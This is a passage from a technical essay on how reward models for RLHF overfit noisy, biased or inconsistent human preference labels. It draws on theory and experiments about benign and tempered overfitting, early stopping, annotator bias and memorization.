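where |μ| is the length of μ. The last term dominates while |μ|² is below p/n. Beyond that, the first term sets a floor that no signal can lower. With 1,000 comparisons and 10 million dimensions, |μ|² must be well above 100, and increasing it stops helping somewhere above 10,000. The floor exists because correct choices cluster around μ and flipped ones around -μ, and the classifier must give both groups positive gaps. The farther apart the groups are, the closer to perpendicular to μ the weights have to be. Without flipped choices there is no floor.

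The requirement of n² dimensions may be stricter than necessary. *Benign Overfitting under Learning Rate Conditions for α Sub-exponential Inputs* (Okudo and Kobayashi, 2024) reports simulations in which maximum-margin classifiers were trained on 200 examples with 5% label noise and up to 1,500 dimensions, far fewer than 200² = 40,000. Training error stayed near zero and test error settled around 5%, even when extreme feature values were much more common than under a bell curve. The paper also proves a version of the theorem for such inputs, which is useful because the features of trained image networks showed similar extremes.

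A more serious concern is that these models contain almost no close pairs, where the two answers are similar in quality. In the example, the better answer leads by seven standard deviations along the signal direction, and annotators flip 20% of choices however large the gap is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, wrong choices are concentrated in close pairs. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied labels that follow this formula, with Gaussian features. For a broad class of such problems, it proved that any classifier that fits every label needs exponentially many examples to get near the best possible accuracy, while gradient descent stopped at the right time needs only polynomially many. In the paper's simulation, with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the error grew as training began to fit every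 label. The feature variances fell like 1/k², which is too fast for benign overfitting in regression as well. Results for well-separated clusters are therefore weak evidence that a reward model can safely memorize choices between similar answers.

### What the classifier minimizes when the linear model is wrong

*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) considers data with a fixed number of head features, which can have almost any distribution, and a high-dimensional tail in which examples are nearly orthogonal. In regression on such data, overfitting is generally not benign unless the linear model is correct. This is because the minimum-norm interpolator minimizes a squared error that gives more weight to examples with short tail parts, so it usually differs from the best linear predictor.

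Classification is more forgiving. As the data and dimensions grow, the maximum-margin classifier's head weights minimize the average of

max(0, 1 - head gap)² / (squared length of the tail part)

where the head gap is the part of the score gap that comes from the head features. The formula follows from the division of labor in the earlier example. If the head supplies a gap of 0.8, the tail has to make up the missing 0.2, and the squared weight this takes is 0.2² divided by the squared length of the tail part. The maximum-margin classifier keeps the total as small as possible. The tail has almost no effect on new pairs, so overfitting is benign if the head weights that minimize this loss also rank correctly.

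Classifiers often fit flipped choices and still rank correctly. Suppose a linear rule separates the true labels with a clear margin and the flips are random. Shamir proved that overfitting is then benign up to some positive flip rate, which depends on the distribution. For distributions with enough symmetry, it is benign at any flip rate below 50%.

A made-up case shows how this can fail. Suppose the head features are quality and length, and the better answer always has higher quality. In 49.5% of pairs, it leads by 10 in quality and the lengths are equal. In another 49.5%, it leads by 1 in quality and is longer by 1. In the last 1%, it leads by 1 in quality and is shorter by 1. Quality alone ranks every pair correctly. But if annotators flip 20% of choices at random and all tail parts have the same norm, the loss is smallest with a weight of about 0.06 on quality and 0.52 on length. The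 classifier then ranks 99% of pairs correctly but misorders every pair in the last group, and more data doesn't help. More weight on quality would fix this, but the tail would need much larger weights to fit flipped choices in pairs with a quality gap of 10.

### Why the size of a gap can be meaningless

Unlike best-of-n, training with a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. A reward model is calibrated if these gaps imply the right preference probabilities. For example, if annotators prefer the better answer 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap should be about 1.4.

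In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the maximum-margin classifier gives every training comparison a gap of 1 and new pairs an average gap of 0.2. If further training only scales up the weights, the average gap on new pairs reaches 1.4 when the weights have grown sevenfold. This correctly implies that annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time. But the weights keep growing, and when they have grown twentyfold, the average gap is 4, which implies a rate of 98%.

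Wu and colleagues measure calibration error as the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. If the true probability is 80%, a completely certain prediction adds 0.04 when it ranks the pair correctly and 0.64 when it ranks the pair incorrectly. They proved that when gradient descent runs to convergence on noisy labels with more dimensions than examples, this error stays at or above some positive constant and the held-out logistic loss becomes infinite. They also proved that good calibration guarantees nearly optimal ranking. However, a classifier can rank well and still be poorly calibrated, as the scaled-up weights in the example show.

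Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier far past the usual stopping point. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its held-out error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, even though its held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They advise using the error rate instead of the loss to decide when to stop. This is good advice for a classifier, but for a reward model, rising loss can be a warning that the gaps between its scores have become too large.

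Raising β can correct the overall scale, but memorization also distorts the gaps relative to one another. In the example, annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time in every new pair, so all the gaps should be 1.4. Even at the best scale, about 95% of the gaps fall between 0.1 and 2.7, which correspond to probabilities of 53% and 94%. Most of this spread comes from chance overlaps with memorized comparisons, and rescaling can't remove it. A policy trained on these scores would have a much stronger incentive to choose the better answer in some pairs than in others, for reasons unrelated to quality.

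## Which kind of overfitting trained networks show

Most of the theorems so far concern linear models with many more features than examples. In practice, developers often collect more data for the same task, so the number of examples grows while the inputs stay equally complex. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues studied this case in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) and found that networks trained until they fit every noisy label usually have higher error than the best possible model but are still better than useless.

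### Three possible limits

Their categories depend on a method's average error on new inputs as the number of training examples goes to infinity. As before, overfitting is benign if this error approaches the best possible. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification tasks, approaches that of random guessing, which for a reward model means misordering half of all pairs. It is tempered if the error approaches a value in between.

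A simple tempered method gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. This fits every training label. Suppose annotators flip 20% of the labels at random. With enough data, the most similar example is almost identical to the new input and has the same true label, but its recorded label is still wrong 20% of the time, so the error settles at 20%. A majority vote among the three most similar examples lowers it to 10.4%. If the number of examples in the vote grows slowly with the dataset, the error goes to zero, although the method no longer fits every label. Mallinar and colleagues call such methods benign too.

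To classify a method, they plot its noise profile. They flip a known fraction of the training labels, train on larger and larger datasets, and measure the error on correctly labeled test data. The noise profile shows the error that each flip rate approaches as the dataset grows. If a perfect classifier would make no errors, a benign method's profile is zero for flip rates below 50%, while the most-similar-example method's profile is a straight line with a slope of one. They have to estimate these limits from datasets large enough that the profile has stopped changing.

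### How much noise a power law lets through

Mallinar and colleagues could calculate the limit for kernel regression. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression is equivalent to linear regression on a set of features, usually infinite, that the kernel defines. Very wide networks behave like kernel regression when trained to convergence.

If the eigenvalues follow a power law, λ_i = i^(-α) with α greater than 1, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues implies that the damage from fitting noise never disappears. Mallinar and colleagues later found that the error on new noisy labels in this case approaches α times the noise variance. With α = 2, fitting the noise doubles the unavoidable error, and with α = 1.1 it adds 10%.

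The calculation gives each direction a learnability between 0 and 1, which is the share of a true pattern in that direction that the model recovers. For a perfect fit, the learnabilities add up to n, the number of examples. Once there is enough data to learn the true function, the error is

noise variance × n / (n - sum of squared learnabilities)

In the earlier regression example with 1,000 examples, the ten head directions have learnabilities of 0.99 and the million tail directions have about 0.001 each. Their squares add up to 10.8, so the error is 1.011 times the noise variance, which matches the earlier estimate of about 1% excess error. A power law has no clean break between head and tail, so many directions have intermediate learnabilities. The squared learnabilities then add up to about n(1 - 1/α) however large n is, and the formula gives an error of about α times the noise variance.

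If the eigenvalues fall much faster than any power law, as they do with the commonly used Gaussian kernel, the error grows without limit. Any fixed positive ridge penalty makes kernel regression benign. The formula relies on approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations with 1,024 examples gave errors close to the prediction.

For very wide networks with the usual ReLU units, α is (d+1)/d, where d is the dimension of the input data. The excess error is therefore the noise variance divided by d. Overfitting is tempered at any fixed d, but the excess error shrinks as d grows, which helps to reconcile the result with the benign theorems. It is unclear what d would be for pairs of long texts.

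### Image classifiers and small language models

Real networks have finite width, so Mallinar and colleagues also measured noise profiles. They trained a Wide ResNet, a type of image-recognition network, to tell animals from vehicles until it fit every label, including the flipped ones. As the training set grew, the error settled above zero. The same happened with a three-layer network on a much easier task, in which the correct label was the same for every input.

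In their classification experiments, the profiles approached lines with a slope of about one, which no theory yet explains. A network trained to the end on 20% flipped labels therefore gets about 20% of clean test cases wrong, much like the method that copies the label of the most similar training example. By contrast, the maximum-margin classifier in the earlier example with 100,000 dimensions misordered about 1.7% of new pairs. If a reward model behaved like these image classifiers, it would agree with 68% of new choices by the same annotators, compared with 80% for a perfect ranker.

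Stopping early avoided most of this damage. On a task with two digits from photographs of house numbers, the error of early-stopped networks approached zero as the data grew, even with many flipped labels. On handwritten digits, a network showed the benign pattern after one pass over the data but the tempered pattern when trained to the end. In a regression experiment, the test error quickly came close to the optimum and started rising once the training error fell below the noise variance. Beyond that point, the network could lower its training error only by fitting noise.

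These experiments date from 2022 and used datasets of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues left open whether networks might overfit benignly on other tasks. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) describe a possible example in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest network's test loss rose between about epochs 100 and 7,000, as the network learned the wrong labels, and then fell again. They call the final state benign, but the network could still be tempered, because a falling loss on a dataset of fixed size doesn't show that the error would approach the optimum with more data. Two smaller networks fit the labels about as well without this second drop, so a good fit to wrong labels doesn't by itself determine whether the test loss will fall again.

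Some evidence also comes from language models, though only on artificial tasks. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers and replaced 5% of the answers with wrong ones. The model first learned to add. After about 4,000 steps, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, even though it had never seen their correct answers. It then memorized the wrong answers, but its accuracy on new sums stayed nearly perfect. Its middle layers still computed the correct digit for many of the corrupted sums, and a later layer overrode it.

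A slope of one would mean about 5% errors on new sums, so this model probably did better than the image classifiers, though the difference is small with so little noise. Du and colleagues expect generalization to collapse at higher noise rates. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports arithmetic experiments with about 80% wrong labels. The models still recovered the rule internally, but fitting the noise suppressed it, and selecting particular neurons could not fully separate the rule from the memorized errors. Neither paper measures how the error changes as the dataset grows, so the two results are isolated points rather than a noise profile.

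### When features barely outnumber examples

One possible reason for the damage is that many networks have too little spare capacity. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, trained a ResNet with about ten parameters per image for 500 epochs on ImageNet, a large photo collection known to contain labeling mistakes. The network performed best in the middle of training. Another ResNet fit the much cleaner CIFAR-10 labels without getting worse, but after the team flipped some of those labels, validation accuracy rose and then dropped sharply.

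Their theorem uses the two-cluster model from the earlier classification example, but the number of dimensions p is a fixed multiple of the number of examples n. If no labels are flipped and the signal is strong enough, the maximum-margin classifier's error goes to zero as n grows. With flipped labels, the error on clean data stays above a positive constant, however large n is. This constant shrinks exponentially as p/n increases, which is consistent with the earlier results showing benign overfitting in much higher dimensions. Wen and colleagues proved that, with a small enough learning rate, stopping at some point during the first pass over the data makes the error go to zero as n grows.

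The earlier example shows how different the two classifiers can be when the number of random dimensions is reduced from 100,000 to 2,000 and the 1,000 comparisons, 20% flip rate and squared signal length of 50 stay the same. Early in training, all gaps are close to zero, so every comparison has about the same influence on the weights, and the weights are close to a multiple of the plain sum of the training vectors. On a new pair, the signal gives the better answer a lead of 30,000 against noise of about 4,500, so the early classifier is almost never wrong.

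But it doesn't fit the flipped choices. On a flipped training comparison, memorization contributes only about 2,000 in favor of the recorded choice, while the signal contributes 30,000 against it. To fit all 200 flipped choices, the angle between the weights and the signal has to increase from about 18 degrees to about 82 degrees. The resulting maximum-margin classifier misorders about 17% of new pairs.

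More capacity should reduce this drop in accuracy, and it did when Wen and colleagues trained ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. The best accuracy during training hardly depended on width, but the final accuracy improved as the networks got wider. A reward model has billions of weights and often only tens of thousands of comparisons, so it has plenty of capacity if we measure capacity by the number of weights. But that measure is not enough, because the kernel results show that even infinitely many features give tempered overfitting if their variances fall too fast.

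### One pass over the comparisons

Training can stop before a reward model fits every choice in its training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained for a single epoch, or one pass over the data. With more epochs, the model quickly overfit and its held-out loss got clearly worse.

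At first, the reward model overfit within a single pass over the data. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the same response could contribute to eight separate updates. Putting all comparisons for a prompt into the same update solved the problem. It improved accuracy as well as held-out loss, so the problem had not just been overconfidence. Held-out loss was a poor guide to how long to train the language models on human-written demonstrations. It got worse after the first epoch, but the team trained for 16 because people preferred the results of longer training.

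More data may not cure this kind of overfitting. In the earlier three-answer example from Zhu and colleagues, one wrong comparison was enough to make the held-out loss infinite. They proved that for every dataset size above 500, there is a problem of this kind where the rarest comparison still appears only about once, and the excess held-out loss has at least a 9% chance of being arbitrarily large. This is a worst case for a real reward model, which doesn't learn each answer's score separately.

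A single pass of training makes one small update for each comparison and never returns to the ones the model still gets wrong, so the model probably leaves many of the wrong choices in the data unfitted. If other developers follow the same recipe, most deployed reward models never interpolate their training data. In that case, theorems about maximum-margin classifiers don't describe them directly, and the results on early stopping are more relevant.

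Early stopping doesn't remove the noise from the weights, though. In the example with 2,000 dimensions, the plain sum fits practically none of the flipped choices, but it still contains the random part of every training comparison. This noise has almost no effect on ordinary new pairs.

### Poor generalization without label noise

A reward model can also generalize poorly when its labels contain no random errors. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) treated an existing reward model's preferences as correct. They used it to label 51,200 comparisons between responses from 17 language models, then trained new reward models on these labels. One with a billion parameters ordered 81.3% of new pairs correctly when the prompts and the responding models were familiar. Its accuracy was 80.8% with new prompts, but only 75.6% with responses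 from four unfamiliar language models. (The last two accuracies are converted from the paper's rank correlations.) The paper calls this over-optimization, although no policy is involved at this stage.

Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to the hidden states, the feature vectors φ(a) that feed the last layer. A score is the product of the length of the last layer's weight vector, the length of the hidden state, and the cosine of the angle between them. The weight vector's length stayed near 1 during training. Since the logistic loss always falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected scores grows, training widened the gap by changing the rest of the network, which moved the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses further apart. The hidden states' lengths became more spread out and shifted on unfamiliar data.

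To counter this, Hong and colleagues added a term to the loss, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization:

λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)²

They argue that this penalizes extreme scores. But its derivative is the same for every score in the batch, so it pushes them all up or down together and can affect the extremes only indirectly. The hidden states still became less dispersed.

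The billion-parameter model's accuracy improved only slightly. When both the prompts and the responding models were new, it ordered 76.0% of pairs correctly instead of 75.3%. Larger models benefited more. Hong and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench, which includes pairs with subtle differences. With λ = 0.001, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 52.1% on the hardest pairs but fell from 88.4% to 85.0% on the easiest, and the overall score hardly changed. A policy trained with this reward model gave answers 39% shorter than those of a policy trained with the standard one. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers, was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the standard policy.

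The evidence that dispersion causes the poor generalization is mixed. A loss that pushes the scores further apart made the reward models less accurate, as the explanation predicts. But a loss that normalized the scores, which should have removed the influence of length, also performed worse. Because the labels had no random errors, these experiments can't show whether fitting wrong choices does any harm.

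### What to measure in a reward model

Researchers could answer that question by measuring a noise profile, and the setup used by Hong and colleagues has most of what they need. An existing reward model would again provide the true order of each pair. Researchers would flip between 0% and 40% of the choices, train on increasingly large subsets, and count how many clean new pairs each model misorders. One set of runs would stop after a single epoch, and another would continue until the model fits every choice. They should also compare random flips with flips that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The experiment must also specify whether the reward model grows with the dataset, since this could change the result.

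The other useful measurement is the spectrum of the feature differences φ(a) - φ(b), which are the inputs in the linear theory. A power law with an exponent near 1 would predict little damage from a perfect fit, at least in regression, and an exponent of 2 would predict a lot. When training updates the whole network, the relevant features are the derivatives of the score with respect to each weight. For 40,500 comparisons, the inner products of the feature differences form a 40,500 by 40,500 matrix, which is large but computable. These features change during training, so one measurement at the start may not be enough.

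Hong and colleagues measured a different effective rank from r_k and R_k for their 8-billion-parameter models. They computed it from the entropy of the hidden states' singular values, using the whole spectrum, including the head. On the training data, it was 23 for the standard reward model and 33 for the regularized one. By the same measure, 1,000 inputs from the benign regression example would score about 880. The last layer's features therefore seem much more concentrated than benign overfitting would require. But these are hidden states of individual responses. Subtracting one response's features from another's cancels what they share, so the spectrum of the differences could be considerably flatter.

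## Which errors in human preferences can be averaged away

The theorems about memorized wrong choices assume that annotators' errors aren't systematically biased. Real annotators make random mistakes, but they also struggle to choose between answers of similar quality, disagree about what makes an answer good, and share tastes that have little to do with quality. More data helps with only some of these errors.

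Imagine that everyone in the annotator pool labels the same pair, with +1 for the first answer and -1 for the second, and let m be the average. The label from one randomly chosen annotator is then

label = m + error

where the error averages zero by definition. Benign-overfitting theory describes when a model can fit this error harmlessly. It doesn't guarantee that m favors the better answer.

Suppose the first answer is better, and let m be the average vote, counting +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second. If annotators flip 20% of their choices at random, m is 0.6. If they follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the quality gap is only 0.2, m is about 0.1. Both averages are positive, so enough data can reveal the right order. If annotators disagree about criteria, m reflects the preference of the larger group in the pool. More data then removes the random variation in who labeled which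 pair, but not the disagreement.

When annotators share a bias, m can be negative. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula but add 0.3 to an answer's score for every 100 words. If the better answer leads by 1 in quality but is 500 words shorter, they score it 0.5 lower than the other answer. A single annotator then picks the better answer 38% of the time, a majority of 11 picks it 20% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it less than 1% of the time. If the only errors were instead random flips of 20% of the labels, a majority of 11 would be right almost 99% of the time.

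As in regression, a favorable effective rank can't correct such a bias, because k* and R_k* depend on the features of the answers, not on the labels. But the model would barely learn a bias toward something that hardly varies in the training pairs.

Checking annotator agreement doesn't solve the problem either. If the better answer in the example were 1,500 words shorter, 97% of annotators would choose the worse one, so the pair would look like one of the most reliable in the dataset. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about biases from shared working conditions.

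### Where the figure of 25% noise comes from

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite a concern that popular preference datasets contain more than 25% noise, giving the example of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The figure comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), in which Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on this dataset, each with the examples in a different order. For about 25% of the training pairs, the models' average score favored the answer the annotator had rejected.

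These disagreements with the annotators come from reward models, and no person relabeled the pairs. Wang and colleagues checked them by having GPT-4 label held-out pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the annotator on only 16% of the 500 pairs where the reward models contradicted the annotator most strongly, 54% of pairs where the models' average gap was near zero, and 96% of the 500 pairs where the models supported the annotator most strongly. The models' strongest disagreements therefore usually look justified, but the 25% of pairs where they disagreed with the annotator also includes many near ties. This method can miss shared biases entirely, because reward models trained on biased labels learn the bias and then agree with those labels.

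Correcting the labels seems to help on balance. In a test reported in *RLTHF* (2025), researchers trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and flipped the 25% of labels that it contradicted. They then trained policies by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Flipping the labels raised the win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7%. On a dataset of summaries, where they flipped 20% of the labels, the win rate rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%.

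In the vote, the reward models' predictions contradicted a quarter of their own training labels, at least on average, so the models had not interpolated those labels. This supports the earlier inference that standard training stops well short of a perfect fit.

Im and Li also cite *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators re-examined part of HH-RLHF. Different thresholds accounted for 37% of the pairs on which the annotators disagreed, as when one finds an answer slightly helpful and another finds it useless. Different criteria accounted for 29% and subjective questions for 28%. In one subjective case, a user wanted more places to visit in San Diego, and annotators had to choose between Legoland and a neighborhood with good shops.

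Only 2% of the contested pairs were clear mistakes, which suggests that modeling disagreement as random label flips leaves out most of the reasons people disagree. The 2% is not the error rate of the whole dataset, because on a clear mistake the new annotators would tend to agree with one another and against the original label.

### How many random flips a model can tolerate

Im and Li analyze DPO and several related methods, which compute an answer's score from the policy itself. The score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. This formula follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem.

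They consider two kinds of noise. One flips each choice with probability ε. The other records the better answer with probability

1/(1 + exp(-gap/ω))

so errors are most common in close pairs, and a larger ω brings every choice nearer to a coin flip. With ω = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Their theorem covers a simple case with only two possible responses. The language model turns each prompt into a feature vector of fixed length. Prompts for which the first response is right cluster around one direction, and the others cluster around another. A parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the share of new examples that the policy gets wrong is at most

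c × exp(-dγ²/(5(2 + γ)))

provided the flip rate is below

1/2 - C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N/N)

d is the number of features, N is the number of examples, and c and C are constants. With 4,096 features and γ = 1, the exponent is -273, so the bound on the error is practically zero. Reducing γ to 0.1 raises the exponent to -3.9, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

The plain sum of training vectors from the earlier classification example helps explain this tolerance. If a fraction ε of the choices are flipped, the sum's signal only shrinks, by a factor of 1 - 2ε. The signal grows in proportion to the number of examples, N, while the noise grows in proportion to √N. Keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio therefore requires the number of examples to grow in proportion to 1/(1 - 2ε)², so 40% flips require 16 times as many examples as 10% flips.

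This guarantee applies only for a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The policy need not have fitted the flipped choices by then, so the result is not a theorem about benign overfitting. Im and Li extend the guarantee to the second kind of noise by converting ω to an equivalent flip rate. The outlook is worse for a policy that fits every label, since Wu and colleagues showed that interpolating Bradley-Terry noise can require exponentially many examples.

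To test the predictions, Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements that do or don't express a particular behavior, flipping between 0% and 50% of the preferences. The statements about "willingness to make acausal trades" formed two groups whose average features were 18.3 apart, compared with 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates on the first set, as the theorem predicts, and fell roughly linearly on both as the flip rate approached 50%. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups better and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less well and tolerated less. Classifying short statements is easier than ranking two long answers, so reward models may tolerate less noise than the models in these experiments.

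In a single choice, errors on close pairs also do less harm than errors on clear ones, because choosing the slightly worse of two answers loses little quality. Across many prompts, however, even score differences between equally good answers can push a policy toward a particular style if they correlate with that style.

### When nothing outvotes a wrong label

Random errors average out only where there are enough comparisons. In the three-answer example from Zhu and colleagues, a thousand comparisons determine the reward gap between the first two answers to within about 0.07. The third answer appears in only one comparison, which has a 27% chance of being wrong, and there are no others to correct it.

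This problem is worse in real datasets because they have many rare cases. If ten such answers are each compared with the best answer once, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be wrongly preferred, and one such error is enough to mislead a policy that maximizes the score.

Stopping early protects against this. Zhu and colleagues proved that if all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first answer has a net of about 461 wins even if it loses to the third, which has a net of 1, so the best answer still scores highest. But the scores also depend on how often each answer appeared. The second answer has a net of about -462, so it scores far below the third, although the two are equally good.

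Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, aims to keep this protection while training for longer. After each pass over the data, it replaces each label with a mixture:

new label = (1 - s) × old label + s × predicted probability

The original label is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost, and s sets how fast the labels change. When a pair has many comparisons, the scores quickly adjust to match the recorded win rates, before the labels have changed much. When a pair has few comparisons, the scores hardly move, so the model keeps predicting about 50%. The labels for that pair drift toward 0.5, where they stop pushing the two scores apart.

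The balance between these speeds matters because training has to end before the well-supported labels fade too. Zhu and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the process can settle only when a pair has equal scores and a label of 0.5, even if the pair has many comparisons.

In simulations with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 answers, standard training overfit, while held-out loss kept falling with the smoothed method. The policy trained on the smoothed scores approached the best possible reward as the KL penalty weakened, though this result comes from only one random seed. The team also tested neural networks on prompts and answers from HH-RLHF, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model supplying the true rewards. Standard reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, and policies trained on them started to lose true reward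 after a few thousand steps. With smoothing, the true reward kept rising.

All the labels in these experiments followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so they contained random errors but no shared bias. Smoothing would not remove a shared bias, because it is designed to preserve the label frequencies for pairs that were compared many times. Zhu and colleagues attribute overfitting and overoptimization to random variation in the labels, but they acknowledge that bias may also contribute.

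A reward model learns from features of answers rather than from each answer separately, so the number of comparisons doesn't measure its coverage. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) define a more general measure, connectivity, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Connectivity is low when two scoring functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons but disagree about the answers in the test set. The paper's bound on the estimation error grows as connectivity falls.

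In one experiment, linear reward models were trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Two safety-focused datasets, including HH-RLHF, had low connectivity to UltraFeedback and gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. A third had much higher connectivity and reached 78%. UltraFeedback's own training data had less connectivity than the third dataset but reached 82%, and the gaps between its scores were larger. Connectivity therefore seems to explain part of the difference in accuracy, although four datasets are too few to be sure.

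### Errors that favor one side

Annotators may also make more mistakes in one direction than in the other. Suppose an annotator who favors whichever answer appears first chooses wrongly 10% of the time when the better answer is first and 30% of the time when it is second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such errors can be equivalent to random flips at the average rate, which is 20% if the better answer comes first half the time. This is because swapping the two answers and reversing the label makes no difference to a model that uses only the difference between the answers' scores.

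This equivalence holds only if the error rate does not depend on the answers' content. Nishimori and colleagues also give the example of an annotator who favors GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. The result is harder to apply to this example, because a reward model can learn to recognize a model's style from its text. If the annotator picks GPT-4's answer in 90% of the pairs where the older model did better, the average label is wrong for all of those pairs, even if they are rare enough to keep the overall error rate low.

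Even errors that could average out don't always do so in training. In one experiment, the team trained networks for a hundred epochs on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was preferred. With the logistic loss, accuracy was 89.8% with no added flips (reversed preferences), 73.9% with 20% flips and 58.3% with 40%. The error rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each point of added flips, close to the slope of one that Mallinar and colleagues found in image classifiers.

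A different loss function prevented much of this damage. For a symmetric loss, the loss at a gap of z and the loss at -z add up to a constant K. With random flips, the average loss is

(1 - ε) × loss(z) + ε × loss(-z) = (1 - 2ε) × loss(z) + εK

so the same scores minimize the loss with or without flips. One such loss reached 86.8% accuracy with 20% flips and 70.8% with 40%, on the same data. Enough information about the true order was therefore present in the noisy labels, but training with the logistic loss did not recover it.

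Shorter training on language data was less sensitive to flipped labels. With one epoch of DPO on HH-RLHF, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate from 84.5% to 79.6%. With a symmetric loss, it fell from 85.8% to 82.1%. All these experiments flipped labels at random, so they don't test the claim about one-sided errors.

### Disagreements that no score can represent

Some patterns of preference don't fit a single score per answer. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair no matter how much data they collect.

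The fit also depends on which pairs developers compare. If nobody compares C with A, scores of 0.69 for A, 0 for B and -0.69 for C fit the other two pairs perfectly. The reward model then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when 67% prefer C to A.

Pukdee and colleagues find that, in general, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry formula was correct and 6.6 when it was not. In both cases, the scores approached the same closest fit.

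Larger networks don't solve this either. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the mismatch by adding up the log-odds of the preferences around a triangle of answers. Score gaps always add up to zero around a triangle, but in the cyclic example the sum is 3 × 0.69 = 2.08. They prove that the average squared sum is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Otherwise, if all the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the logistic loss stays at least a fixed amount above the best possible, whatever the size of the network.

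Scores can rank answers correctly even when they can't reproduce the exact preference probabilities. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry formula requires 88% to prefer A to C. If the true figure is 95%, no scores fit all three probabilities, but they can still put A, B and C in the right order. A cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, is worse because any ranking contradicts the majority on at least one pair.

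### When the exceptions are the correct labels

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) is the source of a July 2026 news report that reward models memorize shortcuts. For each of two preference datasets, the paper trained 25 one-billion-parameter reward models on overlapping subsets. Each comparison was in the training data of 20 models but not the other five. The paper defines memorization as the average probability that the 20 models gave to the recorded choice minus the average that the other five gave.

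The reward models favored longer answers in comparisons they had not seen. When an annotator had preferred the shorter answer, the models tended to get the choice right only after training on it. In PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, the most memorized comparisons often had very short winning answers, some only one word long. The models could also predict preferences for answers that complied with the user's request without training on those comparisons, but they had to memorize preferences for refusals.

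The reward models also learned to favor some of the 21 language models whose answers appear in PRISM, apparently from their style. They could not use this shortcut on the other dataset, which compares answers from the same language model. In that dataset, memorization was high for annotators with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this pattern as an artifact of how the dataset was built.

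In the benign-overfitting examples, the general rule is right and the memorized exceptions are mistakes. Here the rule is partly a shortcut, and some of the exceptions are probably correct. A reward model could memorize every exception and still apply the shortcut to new answers, because memorized exceptions have little effect on new pairs.

The evidence is correlational, and a preference for longer answers may sometimes be reasonable. Verhoeven and colleagues also report that the models memorized mostly easy pairs, in which users strongly preferred one answer, although memorizing the difficult ones would be more useful. In PRISM, this may be partly because the training objective used the strength of each preference, but the same tendency appeared in the other dataset, where the models had no direct access to that information.

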